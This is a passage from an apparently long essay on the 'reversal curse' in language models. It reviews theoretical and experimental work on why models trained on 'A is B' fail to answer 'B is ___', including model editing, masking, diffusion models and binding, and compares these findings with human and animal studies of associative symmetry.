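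This theorem assumes that every name's vector has no overlap with any other, that the network always gives equal weight to the name and the relation, that its inner layer is large enough, and that the problem of finding the smallest table has only one solution. In a test with ten pairs, the trained weights matched the prediction. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned a Llama 3.2 model with about a billion weights on 100 pairs of ordinary first names, matched at random as husbands and wives. After training on forward facts alone, the model answered none of the reverse questions correctly. Their remedy, adding statements that each person is identical to themselves, lets even a one-layer transformer learn the reverse answers, so the limit is not built into the network.

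Neither theorem applies directly to GPT-3, which has dozens of layers and starts fine-tuning with pretrained weights. The names also span several tokens, some of them shared with other names. But if the theorems are a good guide, fine-tuning on name-first sentences should leave the right name no more probable than a random one when the model is given a description, and Berglund and colleagues found this result. The theorems predict only a tie between the names, and GPT-3's scores of zero seem to come from its learned preference for the other celebrities' names.

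If developers forced the scores to be symmetric, so that whatever raises Ben's score in Ann's row also raises Ann's score in Ben's row, a model trained on "John is tall" might learn to write "tall is John", as Zhu and colleagues point out. Most sentences, like this one, can't be reversed, so it is usually right to learn in one direction. Kitouni and colleagues found a similar problem with relations. When they added copies of the training sentences with the names swapped and nothing to mark them as reversed, the model gave the answer for the wrong relation 44% of the time. For example, if Ann is Ben's child, such a model may answer that Ben is Ann's child. Marking the reversed copies with special tokens removed the errors.

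### How trained models look facts up

The table is an extreme simplification, but research on trained models suggests that they also look up facts from one end. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) examined how a model completes a sentence about a subject. The main parts of a transformer layer are an attention mechanism and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's representation separately. In the lower layers, the MLPs add many of the subject's attributes to its representation. Attention then picks out the attribute needed to complete the sentence.

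On this account, a model asked about Tom Cruise's mother would first retrieve a representation of Cruise that already includes several facts about him, and the word "mother" would determine which of them becomes the answer. A model asked about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son would start from a representation of Pfeiffer instead. If training never added "mother of Tom Cruise" to that representation, attention can't extract the answer from it, however much the network stores under Cruise's name.

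The evidence for this account is partly indirect. To identify the attributes, the researchers translated the network's internal states into words from its vocabulary, and they acknowledge that this only approximates what the states contain, especially in early layers. They also did not test reverse questions. But others have tested a prediction that follows from the account. If a fact is stored under its subject, altering it there should change the network's answers to forward questions but not to reverse ones.

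### Edits that work in one direction

Model editing lets researchers change a single fact in a model without retraining it. One method, ROME (Meng and colleagues, 2022), locates the weights through which a fact has its effect and alters them. In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested nine editing methods in both directions, and they later extended their tests to newer models. They inserted false facts because the model could not have learned these anywhere else.

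For example, one edit makes Paris the capital of England. The forward question is "Which country is Paris the capital of?" and the reverse question is "What is the capital of England?" The table gives some results for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. AlphaEdit, a more recent method, also changes the weights. IKE puts the new fact into the prompt with some worked examples and leaves the weights unchanged.

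| Method | Forward question | Reverse question | Reverse, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.69% | 0.24% | 34.86% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.45% | 0.88% | 30.24% |
| IKE | 97.99% | 51.78% | 76.83% |

After one edit with ROME, the model said that Geoffrey Chaucer wrote "The Adventure of Charles Augustus Milverton", a Sherlock Holmes story. When asked who wrote the story, it still answered Conan Doyle.

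This test is harder than the one with invented celebrities because the new fact has to replace an old one. The researchers used only cases in which the model already gave the old answer to the reverse question. Competition from the old answer probably explains why even IKE succeeded only about half the time, although models reverse facts in the prompt almost perfectly when nothing contradicts them. But it can't fully explain the scores near zero. Xu and colleagues found that after most edits, the probability of the new answer to the reverse question was the same as before or lower, so the edits had not created a weak reverse link that was merely less likely to produce an answer than the old one.

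Forward recall may explain the much higher scores in the last column, since a yes-or-no question contains both names. Most answers after editing with ROME and AlphaEdit were still wrong, however. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) describes the problem as common to all editing algorithms.

The evidence does not establish Xu and colleagues' conclusion that edited models merely memorise new facts without fully understanding them. An edit changes a few weights directly to produce a particular answer, without giving the model the chance to learn the fact from many sentences. The results show where the fact about Paris is stored, and that a separate set of weights controls what the model says about the capital of England.

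Editing also shows that word order alone does not fully explain the problem. Diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens throughout a text instead of always predicting the next one, can in principle learn to predict in either direction. But *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that a change to their weights can work when a question starts from one end of a fact and still fail when it starts from the other. The paper distinguishes between whether a prediction is available to a model and whether a given question can elicit it. Its editing method therefore prepares the new fact for questions from both ends.

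### The factorisation curse

Kitouni and colleagues argue that the reversal curse is one case of a more general failure they call the factorisation curse. A model has it if the probability it gives to a text depends on the order in which it predicts the tokens. It may predict the text perfectly in the order used in training and badly in another. On this view, the model fails on "B is A" because it learned to predict B from A, and the failure has little to do with the meaning of "is".

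They tested this with pairs of meaningless token sequences, so that failures of logic or vocabulary could not explain the results. Each pair consisted of a key and a value, and the model had to supply one when given the other. The training data included all the pairs and some sample questions. A left-to-right model gave the right value for a key 100% of the time and the right key for a value 0% of the time.

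Training on every sequence backwards as well as forwards also left the reverse score at 0%, because the names span several tokens. Reversing the tokens turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", so the model learns to produce the parts of her name in the wrong order. To answer the reverse question, it has to predict the name in its usual order after the description, and neither the original sentences nor the reversed ones train that prediction. When the researchers kept each item intact and swapped only the positions, the model solved the task.

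The result was similar but less extreme with real text. Kitouni and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Mistral 7B on Wikipedia passages, after which it answered about 21% of forward questions and about 5% of reverse questions correctly. Its reverse score had been roughly the same at the start of fine-tuning, so the passages seem to have added almost nothing in that direction. The researchers suggest that the few correct reverse answers came from facts that had already appeared in the other order in its training data.

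The factorisation curse also predicts failures other than reversals. Suppose a model has memorised a database of footballers in which each name comes before the player's position and nationality. It may describe any player perfectly but invent names when someone asks for players of a given nationality in a given position. In another experiment, a model was given several paths leading from one starting point and had to write out the path to a given destination. Only the first step is difficult, because the paths don't branch after that. During training, the model can predict each later step from the one before it, so training does little to teach it to plan for the destination. A left-to-right model chose the right path 50% of the time, no better than chance, while a model trained to predict any part of the text from any other part always chose correctly.

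Zhu and colleagues proved a similar result for chains of facts. If their one-layer transformer learns "A → B" and "B → C" from separate sentences, it does no better than chance at going directly from A to C. It can reach C by writing out B first, because each step is then a prediction it was trained to make. The failure to reverse a fact is thus related to a wider failure to combine facts from separate sentences. Both are failures of inferential integration, the use of stored information for purposes other than the one it was learned for.

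The factorisation curse concerns only the order in which a model predicts the tokens of one text, but a reverse question is a different text, with B at the beginning. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* points out that practice at filling the blank in "___ is B" does not automatically help with "B is ___". Something in the network must also connect the two positions. So the choice of which tokens to predict is probably not the only cause of the reversal curse, though it is a major one and has the clearest experimental support.

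### What the cause implies

This explanation favours the view that the model has the fact but can't retrieve it for every question. In the table with Ann and Ben, Ben's row is empty, but anyone who looks down his column will find his highest score in Ann's row and can infer that she is his wife. The information is in the weights, but the network can't use it directly because it only reads along the row of the name in the question. It could in effect read down the column if it were able to go through the names one at a time and stop at the one whose husband is Ben. Models that think before answering appear to succeed on reverse questions this way.

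The table has no link from Ben to Ann that a cue could strengthen, so a hint can help only by giving the network another place to start, such as Ann's name. The comparison with a word on the tip of one's tongue is misleading in this respect, because it suggests that the answer is stored in the right place and only needs a stronger cue.

The fact that the fault lies in storage does not show that the models have concepts. The network with four names has no concept of marriage or of Ben on anyone's view, yet it has the reversal curse for the reason just described. A mind without unified concepts would also have some mechanism that produced its answers. If the models lack concepts, we should expect to find a set of separate one-way links, and the explanation describes in detail how they work without concepts.

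A defender of the no-concepts reading could add that Ben's row and Ben's column share only the label we have given them. One set of numbers determines the network's output when Ben is in the question, an unrelated set determines when it gives his name as the answer, and nothing makes the two sets about the same man. This is a fair description of the table, but it doesn't apply to every network with the curse. Zhu and colleagues' transformer uses the same vector for a name in both the question and the answer, and it still fails to reverse facts.

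The work on factual recall is more relevant to whether models have concepts than the cause of the curse is. If a model uses a single representation of Cruise to answer questions about his mother, his films and his birthplace, it has more than a collection of links from one string to another. Using one representation for many thoughts about him would be close to what Evans meant by a single ability behind all the thoughts in a row of the grid. But the finding covers only things that appear as the subject of a question. It doesn't show whether the Pfeiffer that the model retrieves as an attribute of Cruise is connected to the representation it uses when a question begins with her name.

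## Does a model that can reverse facts hold one representation of each thing?

Evans held that all of a person's thoughts about a particular individual depend on one ability. If he was right, a language model with a concept of Mary Lee Pfeiffer should have something similar. In a neural network, the nearest equivalent would be a representation of Pfeiffer that the network uses both when a question begins with her name and when her name is the answer. Researchers have now built or trained several kinds of model that can reverse facts. If these models have one such representation for each person and ordinary models don't, the reversal curse would be stronger evidence of missing concepts than it has seemed so far.

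### Two ways of failing to bind

The binding problem in neuroscience is the old question of how a brain joins information from different places into a single percept or piece of knowledge. In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Boshi Wang and Huan Sun argue that the curse is a failure of binding. Language models are good at joining the pieces of a name, such as "Mary", "Lee" and "Pfeiffer", into one representation in their lower layers. But according to Wang and Sun, they are bad at conceptual binding, which joins everything learned about a thing into one body of knowledge.

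Wang and Sun suggest two causes. One is inconsistency, meaning that a network represents the same thing differently in different roles. When Pfeiffer's name is in the question, the network forms a representation of her in its lower layers as it processes the name. When her name is the answer, the network forms a representation of her in its upper layers before it outputs the name. Ordinary training does nothing to make the two representations match. By contrast, a person who reads about the host city of the 2024 Olympics, and later about the political centre of the French Revolution, connects both descriptions to Paris.

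The other cause is entanglement, in which learning about one thing disturbs the representation of another. A transformer does not keep its representation of a person in a separate place where training could update it alone. It computes the representation afresh from the name, using weights that many names share. Suppose that Daphne Barrington and an unrelated Daphne Whitlock appear in the same training step. Let a and b be their representations, and let α and β record how strongly each name activates the units of the layer below. Wang and Sun show that a training step of size η changes Barrington's representation by

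Δa = −η‖α‖² (∂L/∂a) − η(α·β) (∂L/∂b)

where L is the model's error. The ∂L/∂a part moves Barrington's representation in the direction that reduces the error about her. The ∂L/∂b part moves it in the direction that would reduce the error about Whitlock, which has nothing to do with Barrington. The size of this disturbance depends on α·β, the overlap between the units that the two names activate. If they activate no units in common, the disturbance is zero.

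### Networks that start with concepts

To find out whether transformers can learn reversal at all, Wang and Sun first removed names from the problem by giving each thing and each relation its own vector, as if the network already had the concepts. They made up random facts using six pairs of converse relations. The training data contained every fact about one group of things in both directions, but each fact about another group in only one direction. The researchers tested the network on the missing directions.

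Standard transformers learned to reverse facts under these conditions. Wang and Sun measured success by mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the position of the right answer in the network's ranking. A network scores 1 if it always ranks the right answer first and 0.5 if it always ranks it second. Networks with between 1 and 18 layers scored from 0.81 to 0.975. These scores somewhat overstate performance, because each is the best that a network reached on the test questions at any point in training. Zhu and colleagues also trained a transformer on examples of both orders, and it did no better than chance, but they used only 140 such pairs. Wang and Sun used thousands of things and trained for three million steps.

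The researchers then put names back. Each name had two tokens, like a first name and a surname, and each token appeared in the names of ten things. A standard transformer that had to predict the tokens got 0.0% of the reversals right, no matter how many layers it had.

To make the representations consistent, Wang and Sun used a joint-embedding predictive architecture, a design that the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, in which a network predicts a representation instead of the raw input. In their version, the lower layers turn each name into a representation, and the upper layers predict the representation of the answer. Training pulls the prediction towards the representation that the lower layers give the correct name and pushes it away from those of other things. A person then has the same representation whether they are the subject of the question or the answer.

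The new design could reverse facts learned in only one direction. It scored 0.864 with one lower and one upper layer, but only 0.230 with three lower and eighteen upper layers. Wang and Sun expected this decline because disturbances from entanglement should accumulate across layers. When twenty things shared each token instead of ten, the scores of some deeper networks fell almost to zero.

Deep networks can be hard to train for other reasons, so the better evidence for entanglement comes from changing the layer that processes names. Wang and Sun replaced it with a memory layer, which has a very large number of units but activates only a few for each name, so different names hardly overlap. Scores rose sharply. Widening the ordinary layers instead raised scores only a little, although it gave the name-processing part nearly as many effective weights (61.1 million compared with 61.4 million).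 The memory layer did not help a standard transformer that predicts tokens, which suggests that inconsistency is the main obstacle and that entanglement matters once a network has overcome it.

These experiments are good evidence that a common representation for both roles makes reversal possible. They don't show that models need one to reverse facts, or that a model which reverses facts has learned one without it being built in. Wang and Sun built the common representation into the design, which required knowing in advance where in the network each representation would form. They also acknowledge that the memory layer relies on each thing having exactly one name. If a composer also wrote under a pseudonym, the layer would make it harder to connect the two names.

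The same design, with a memory layer, could also combine facts learned from separate sentences. After learning that X equals 5, Y equals 3 and X plus Y equals Z, it could often work out that Z equals 8 (mean reciprocal rank 0.718). Standard transformers failed at this. The result goes beyond reversal to inferential integration, although the network had been trained on a great many sums of this kind.

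### How much of the reverse direction do the remedies train?

Other researchers have used ordinary language models, or close variants, and changed how they are trained. Whether their results bear on concepts depends partly on how much the model was trained to make the prediction that the reverse question requires.

| Remedy | What the model learns from for a tested fact "A is B" | Does it practise producing A from B? |
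|---|---|---|
| Reverse training | The sentence and a copy in reverse order | Yes |
| Masking, including diffusion models | The sentence with some words hidden | Yes, but with A still placed before B |
| Identity statements | The sentence and statements such as "The wife of A's husband is A" | No |

Golovneva and colleagues doubled the training text by adding a copy of each passage with its words in reverse order. In the version that keeps the words within each name in their original order, "Cruise was born in Syracuse, New York, to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" would become something like "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse, New York in born was Cruise". The model reads the copy from left to right as usual, so it learns to produce Cruise's name after his mother's.

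On the invented celebrities, this raised the reverse score of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights from 0% to 89.7% when the model had to supply a name. When it had to supply a description, the score rose only from 4% to 6%, because the copies kept names intact but broke up descriptions. Reversing the order of random segments of up to 25 tokens left many descriptions whole, and the scores were then 99% for names and 70% for descriptions.

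Success of this kind is weak evidence of concepts, because the model has practised both directions. Another experiment by Golovneva and colleagues suggests that it may not involve a representation of the person. They used biographies of 100,000 invented people and asked the model to identify a person from all the details in the biography. After reverse training that kept the order of words within names, the model gave the right full name 99% of the time, but when asked for the surname alone, it was right 0.3% of the time. After training that reversed the order of all words, including those within names, it gave the right surname 99.3% of the time but never the right full name.

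Someone who can identify a person from a biography and give their full name can also give just the surname. The model seems to have learned only to produce a particular string of words from the details. Golovneva and colleagues explain that a model may be unable to retrieve the later part of a name until it has written the earlier part. The model may have reached a representation of the person but been able to produce only the beginning of the name from it. But such a representation would be much less useful than an ability to think of the person, because what the model could do with it would depend on where the name starts.

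### What masking teaches a model

In masked training, a model fills in hidden words, so when A is hidden in "A is B", the model has to predict A from B. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared ordinary training with two forms of masking. Most of their tests used BERT-Large, an older model with 340 million weights that was designed for masking, and Gemma 3, a left-to-right model with 4 billion weights. For left-to-right models such as Gemma, they put a masked copy of each sentence before the intact one, so the model still predicted text from left to right but had to work out the hidden words from the visible ones.

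They ran four tests. In the simplest, they trained small models from scratch on three-token facts about a thousand made-up things. The others used the comparisons of imaginary things such as femp and glon, the invented celebrities, and the hierarchy of renamed animals and objects from the work by Lampinen and colleagues. The training data contained many facts in both directions, but the tested facts appeared in only one. Models trained the ordinary way scored near zero in the reverse direction, and both forms of masking did better on all four tests. The table gives the scores for three of the tests, including those for a control in which training never hid A.

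| Test | Masking on both sides | Left-to-right with masking | A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Imaginary things | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The control shows that a model can answer with A only if it has practised producing A. Seeing both names at once is not enough. Coda-Forno and colleagues also tried hiding A and the relation but never B. The model then failed the ordinary forward question, to which B is the answer, even though B had been visible in every training sentence. It had learned to use B as a cue but not to produce it, which is strong evidence that a model can learn these two uses of a name separately, as the inconsistency conjecture predicts.

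Diffusion language models also learn by masking. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* explains how their practice with "___ is B" can carry over to the reverse question, "B is ___". In a diffusion network with one layer, the word B adds the following amount to the score for A at the blank:

attention from the blank to B × Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) is a stored number that measures how strongly B supports the answer A. In many modern designs, word positions affect only attention, so Y(A, B) is the same whether B comes before or after the blank. Training on "___ is B" raises Y(A, B), and the network can then use the higher value for "B is ___", as long as the blank still attends to B.

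The researchers tested this by changing how the network represents position. On sequences of ten tokens, a one-layer network got 11.5% of reverse questions right when positions could also affect the stored evidence. It got 43.1% right with RoPE, a common method in which positions affect only attention, and 99.8% with ALiBi, another such method that changes the attention less between the two orders. A left-to-right network of similar size got none right. The pattern also appeared, less neatly, in large models. After training on facts about parents and children in one direction, two diffusion models with 7 and 8 billion weights answered 43.7% to 54% of the reverse questions correctly, while three left-to-right models answered 0.5% to 15.9% correctly.

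The diffusion network uses the same number for two word orders. It uses a different number, Y(B, A), to produce B from A. The theory therefore explains how a model can answer a reverse question, but it doesn't suggest that the model has joined the two directions into a single piece of knowledge.

Diffusion models don't always cope with new wordings either. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained the diffusion model LLaDA on statements such as "A's parent is B" and on one form of question about them. The model correctly answered 92% of questions such as "Who is A's parent?" and 46.7% of the reverse questions, such as "Who is B's child?". But it correctly answered only 24.5% of questions such as "Whose child is A?", and direction can't explain this failure, because these questions also give A and ask for B. Practice with a single form of question may have made the model too rigid,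 but a model with a flexible grasp of A and of parenthood should recognise that "Who is A's parent?" and "Whose child is A?" ask for the same person.

He and colleagues attribute some of the errors to the model assembling names piece by piece, which can produce half of one name and half of another. To address this, they hide whole names at a time during training and also train the model on 200 pairs in both directions and on converse relations. This raised the score on "Who is B's child?" only from 46.7% to 49.8%, and on "Whose child is A?" from 24.5% to 28.1%.

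### Adding statements that everyone is themselves

Ma and colleagues propose a remedy that is more interesting for the question of concepts, because it doesn't train the reverse direction. They add statements that convey no information, such as "The name of Ben is Ben". The earlier table of who was married to whom, cut down to Ann and Ben, shows why this could help. The score x is the reverse link, from Ben to Ann.

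| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | x | 0 |

Training on "Ann's husband is Ben" requires only the 1 in Ann's row. Gradient descent again tends towards the table with the smallest nuclear norm, which here is 1 + |x|. The smallest table has x = 0 and no reverse link. If training also includes identity statements, the two zeros have to become ones, and the nuclear norm is

√(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|)

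This is about 2.24 when x is 0 and falls to its minimum of 2 when x is 1. The smallest table now contains the reverse link, although no training sentence required it. This argument simplifies the proof by Ma and colleagues, which covers many couples and includes the relation words.

With x = 1, Ann's row and Ben's row are identical. The table reverses the fact by representing the couple as a unit, and the word "husband" or "wife" selects one of them. At least in a table this small, reversal comes from merging two people, whereas a thinker with concepts of both would distinguish them.

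Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 on facts about 100 couples, along with plain identity statements such as "The name of Ann is Ann." The model never learned to reverse the facts, and it often answered that Ben's wife was Ben. When they replaced the identity statements about the wives with ones like "The wife of Ann's husband is Ann" and repeated each forward fact six times, the model answered about half of the reverse questions correctly.

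The model was never trained on a sentence that used Ben's name to ask who his wife is. It learned who the wife of "Ann's husband" is and applied this to "Ben", as if it had understood that both expressions refer to the same man. However, Ma and colleagues show that the task has the same form as a looser kind of inference. A model learns that one person lives in Japan and speaks Japanese, then learns that someone else lives in Japan, and concludes that the second person speaks Japanese too. Similarly, the model gives "Ann's husband" and "Ben" the same wife because they share a name. If there were two men called Ben, this reasoning would lead the model to conclude that Ann was the wife of both.

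The results also depended heavily on the length of the names. When the names were single-token numbers, the model answered nearly all the reverse questions correctly, but with three-token names it answered only 10% correctly. If the model had linked the people themselves, the length of their names should have made little difference, unless it identified the right person but failed to spell the name.

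### One fact, two entries

Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded activity in the MLP layers of the models that had learned to reverse facts through masking. They did this just before the model supplied the missing name, once for each direction of a fact. They then measured the angle between the two states and averaged the results over 20 facts. If the model used a single representation of the fact for both directions, the two states should be closer to each other than to the states for unrelated facts, but they were far apart.

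Two states can be far apart and still be related in a regular way. For instance, adding the same vector might always turn a fact's state into the state of its reverse. To test for this, Coda-Forno and colleagues took each fact's forward state and subtracted either its reverse state or the state of another fact. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that can detect only straight-line patterns, to tell the two kinds of difference apart. After left-to-right training with masking, the probe could not distinguish a fact's reverse from an unrelated fact. After training with masking on both sides, it could not distinguish the reverse from another fact about the same subject. The researchers conclude that the models behave as though they store the two directions as separate entries.

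The conclusion is plausible, and it fits the finding that a model must be trained to produce A before it can answer with A. But the measurements come from fairly small models and a handful of facts, and a linear probe can miss a more complicated connection, as the researchers point out. The two methods also give conflicting results about how the models organise their knowledge. The angles suggest that left-to-right training with masking groups facts by subject more strongly than masking on both sides does, while the probe suggests the opposite.

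Another difficulty is that the researchers compared the model's states just before it answered. At that point it is about to write Pfeiffer's name in one case and Cruise's in the other, so we should expect the states to differ. The comparison with unrelated facts partly allows for this, since those states also lead to different names. But to find a common representation of Pfeiffer, we would have to compare the model's state when it reads her name with its state when it is about to write it. So the lack of a common representation of the fact does not show that the model represents Pfeiffer twice.

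A library's card catalogue might list a book on one card under its author and on another under its title. A librarian could lose one card and keep the other, but both give the same shelf number and lead to the same book. Similarly, a model could have one entry for Cruise's mother and another for Pfeiffer's son, both of which use the same representation of Pfeiffer. The model would then meet the requirement of Evans's explanation, which is a single ability to think of her, not a single record of each fact about her.

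The models had also learned more than an association between two names. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained them on "femp are more dangerous than glon", then gave them the false beginning "glon are more dangerous than". A model that had only associated the two words would have completed it with "femp", but these models never did. The researchers accept that, judged by behaviour, this could count as real generalisation, and that whether the model uses one memory or two is then a debate about implementation. For a philosopher who defines concepts by what a thinker can do, that may settle the question. But Evans's explanation is partly about implementation, because he holds that a thinker uses the same ability in different thoughts.

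### Evidence for a shared structure

The best evidence that a network can develop common representations by itself comes from *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*. The researchers trained transformers with 206 million weights from scratch on facts about 1,000 invented families. For half of the families, the training data included every fact about husbands, wives, parents, children and siblings. For the other half, it listed each person's sons and daughters but not their father and mother. To name the father of someone in that half, the network had to reverse what it had learned about his children.

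All 27 networks learned the training facts perfectly, but only some could name the missing parents. This depended partly on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each step and so discourages a network from memorising every fact separately. Every network trained with little weight decay had the reversal curse, while with more, some still had it and others answered almost perfectly, depending on the random numbers training started with.

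The researchers compared one network that could reverse facts with one that could not. They tested whether a single grid of numbers M for each relation, together with one vector for each person, could predict who is related to whom. For Ann's vector a and Ben's vector b, the score for "Ann's husband is Ben" would be

aᵀMb = bᵀMᵀa

where the raised T means that rows and columns change places. The right-hand side is the score for "Ben's wife is Ann". A network organised in this way needs only one grid for "husband" and "wife", and it uses the same vector for Ben whether he comes first or second. In the middle layers of the successful network, this description picked out the right relative more than 95% of the time, where chance was about 33%. When the researchers turned the grid for one relation on its side, it also served for the converse. In the failed network, the description was often no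 better than chance.

For this comparison, the researchers used only families whose facts had all appeared in training. The failed network could therefore produce those facts in both directions without error, yet it showed no sign of the common structure. This is the clearest evidence that a network can answer correctly in both directions without a unified representation, by memorising a separate list of facts for each direction.

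A general weakness of probes is that they can find patterns the network doesn't use. The researchers partly addressed this objection by editing the networks. When they changed one fact in a network with the common structure, its answers to the reverse question and to related questions changed to match. In networks without the structure, the edit worked only for the fact itself. We would expect this if the successful networks use shared representations and the others store each fact separately.

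However, the families have only eight relations, and everyone in a family shares a surname, so the network can tell from the surname which ten people to consider. Nobody has shown that a large model trained on ordinary text develops the same structure for people like Cruise and Pfeiffer. An editing experiment could look for it without relying on reversal. Researchers would alter a model's representation of Pfeiffer as it processes her name, for example to change her profession, then ask it for the profession of Tom Cruise's mother. If the answer changed, the model would probably be using the same representation of her in both cases, even if it still couldn't name her son.

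## Do people and other animals have the same limit?

People have concepts if anything does, so if people also fail to reverse what they have learned, the same failure can't by itself show that a language model has no concepts. The strength of this parity argument depends on which human failures we compare with the model's. Reciting the alphabet backwards is hard, but it has little in common with inferring that Omar is Nadia's pupil from the fact that Nadia is Omar's teacher. Psychologists have also studied how well people who have learned pairs of words can recall the first word from the second. The reversal curse is most like this test, because the model has to recall a name from the description paired with it.

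### Reciting a list backwards

Many people asked which letter comes before Q will start around M and recite the alphabet until they reach Q. Someone who knows a poem by heart may likewise have to start at the top of a verse to find the line before a given one. A reasoning model does much the same when it goes through actors and their mothers to find Pfeiffer's son.

Psychologists usually study backward recall with short lists of digits or words. In a 1995 experiment that Berglund and colleagues describe, Shu Chen Li and Stephan Lewandowsky found that changing the visual and spatial features of the material affected backward recall but not forward recall. They concluded that people retrieve a list differently in the two directions. In 2003, John Thomas, Haley Milner and Karl Haberlandt timed responses and concluded that people retrieve the items in the same order whether they report them forwards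 or backwards. Neither account implies that people who learn a list forwards can recall it equally well backwards.

People who learn a list in one order also learn something about the reverse order, even though they may be unable to recite the list backwards. The memory researcher Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables and reported in 1885 that learning them backwards a day later took less work than learning new ones. Berglund and colleagues looked for a sign of such learning in GPT-3's probabilities and did not find one.

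Memorized lists are easy examples for the argument that people share this limit yet still have concepts, since someone who can't recall the previous line of a poem may understand every line of it. But a critic can fairly reply that the order of the lines is not a fact about what the poem describes, while the reversal curse affects facts such as who directed a film or who someone's mother is.

### Recalling one word from another

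In a typical word-pair experiment, people study pairs such as "table–river", then see one word and try to recall the other. *Simultaneous learning of directional and non-directional stimulus relations in baboons (Papio papio)* (Chartier and Fagot, 2022) describes studies from the 1950s and 1960s in which people who had seen the words in one order could also recall the first word when shown the second. The association in the untrained direction also affected how easily they learned new pairs containing one of the old words.

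Psychologists disagreed about whether the two directions are equally strong. In 1962, Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz argued that forming a forward association also creates a backward one of the same strength, a view now known as associative symmetry. On this view, people do worse in one direction because one of the words is harder to produce, whatever the cue. In their experiments, recall was equal in both directions when both words were equally easy to produce.

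The rival view is that people learn two separate links. Equal average recall in the two directions is consistent with both views, because someone who recalls 60% of the pairs in each direction might be recalling the same pairs both times or partly different ones. In 2002, Michael Kahana tested the same pairs in both directions and found that success in one direction strongly predicted success in the other. This favours a single association, although a person who paid close attention to a pair might also have formed two strong links at once.

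Foreign vocabulary shows why availability matters. An English speaker who has just learned that the Finnish word "talo" means "house" will usually find it easier to recall "house" from "talo" than "talo" from "house". "House" is already familiar, whereas "talo" is a new string of sounds that the learner has to assemble. Recall could therefore be harder in one direction even if the link between the words is equally strong in both.

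Availability may also explain part of the models' failure with invented celebrities, since fine-tuned models tend to answer with names they were trained to produce. It doesn't explain the failure with Tom Cruise, whose name is far more familiar than his mother's. Availability alone should have made it easier to name her son than to name his mother.

*Cling together, swing together* reports a small recent test of 130 people who had learned to connect the names Max and Ron with the adjectives "neat" and "calm". They saw each word and chose its partner or said they didn't know. They were right 58% and 61% of the time when given a name, and 55% and 57% of the time when given an adjective. Their scores were significantly above 50% only when they were given a name, but that does not show that the two directions differed. Comparing the scores with 50% was also harsh, because nearly a fifth of people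 said they didn't know. Given "calm", 57% chose Ron and only 25% chose Max. Neither direction showed anything like GPT-3's almost total failure in reverse.

### Drawing the converse of a fact

Remembering a word pair is different from understanding a fact, because the words have no meaning as a pair beyond the pairing itself. Berglund and colleagues open their paper by saying that a person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. They treat this as obvious and cite no experiment. It is surely true of most people who have just heard the sentence, but a month later it would depend on whether "the first woman in space" still reminded them of Tereshkova.

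Answering a reverse question from memory can involve recalling the fact from the cue and then inferring what it implies in the other direction. Models can usually make that inference when the fact is in the prompt, so their trouble with facts from training is mostly with recall, which is what experiments with word pairs test.

People also make the opposite mistake and reverse things that they shouldn't. If A has always come before B, it doesn't follow that A will come after B. In Chartier and Fagot's example, strong winds uproot trees, but an uprooted tree is no reason to expect strong winds next. A learner that reversed every sequence would make many such errors, so readiness to reverse is not in itself a sign of good reasoning.

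Human reasoning also depends on its setting, more than the comparison with models may suggest. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* cites evidence that people reason differently depending on the context and the wording of the instructions, and that the meaning of a problem affects people and language models in similar ways. This is a reason not to conclude from a failure in one setting that an ability is missing, but it doesn't show that people share the models' failure to reverse facts.

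### Teaching animals one order

*Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species* illustrates symmetry with a child who learns the word "door", so that the word brings a door to mind and a door brings the word to mind. Researchers test animals for symmetry with a task called matching to sample. For example, an animal sees a red patch and gets a reward for choosing a vertical line over a horizontal one. In the test, it sees the vertical line and has to choose between red and another colour.

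In 1982, Murray Sidman and his colleagues gave this kind of test to rhesus monkeys, baboons and preschool children. Most of the children reversed the pairs after very little training. The monkeys and baboons failed, even though the researchers tried several variations to help them. In one, the animals first learned to match each item to itself, so they had already seen every item both as the sample and as a choice.

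Later studies have occasionally found symmetry in animals. Chartier and Fagot summarise two reviews that covered 40 animal studies. Sixteen of these found no evidence of symmetry, while seven found clear evidence of it with no obvious alternative explanation. Five of the seven used pigeons, two used sea lions and none used monkeys or apes. All seven gave the animals some training besides the one-way pairs, usually in matching items to themselves.

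Urcuioli (2015) adapted the title of Sidman's paper for *A successful search for symmetry*. Navarro and Wasserman (2025), in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*, describe his explanation of why pigeons usually fail symmetry tests. A pigeon may treat the same picture as two different things, depending on whether it appears as the sample or as one of the choices. If so, the test presents items that are new to the pigeon instead of reversing a pair it has learned. Training the bird to match each picture to itself could lead it to treat the picture as the same thing in both roles.

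This closely resembles Wang and Sun's conjecture that a language model represents Pfeiffer differently when her name is in the question and when it is the answer. The remedies are also similar, since Ma and colleagues got a model to reverse some facts by adding statements about identity. But neither remedy works reliably. Plain identity statements did not help Llama 3.2, and matching pictures to themselves does not readily produce symmetry in pigeons that have to choose between two pictures.

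*Categorization does not promote symmetry in Guinea baboons (Papio papio)* (2016) described symmetry as extremely difficult to obtain in animals. Chartier and Fagot later looked for a weaker effect in 20 Guinea baboons. Each baboon learned two pairs of shapes until it was right at least 80% of the time on both. They then reversed the order within each pair and rewarded the baboon either for keeping the original pairs or for swapping the partners. A baboon that had learned nothing about the reverse direction should have started at 50% correct in both cases.

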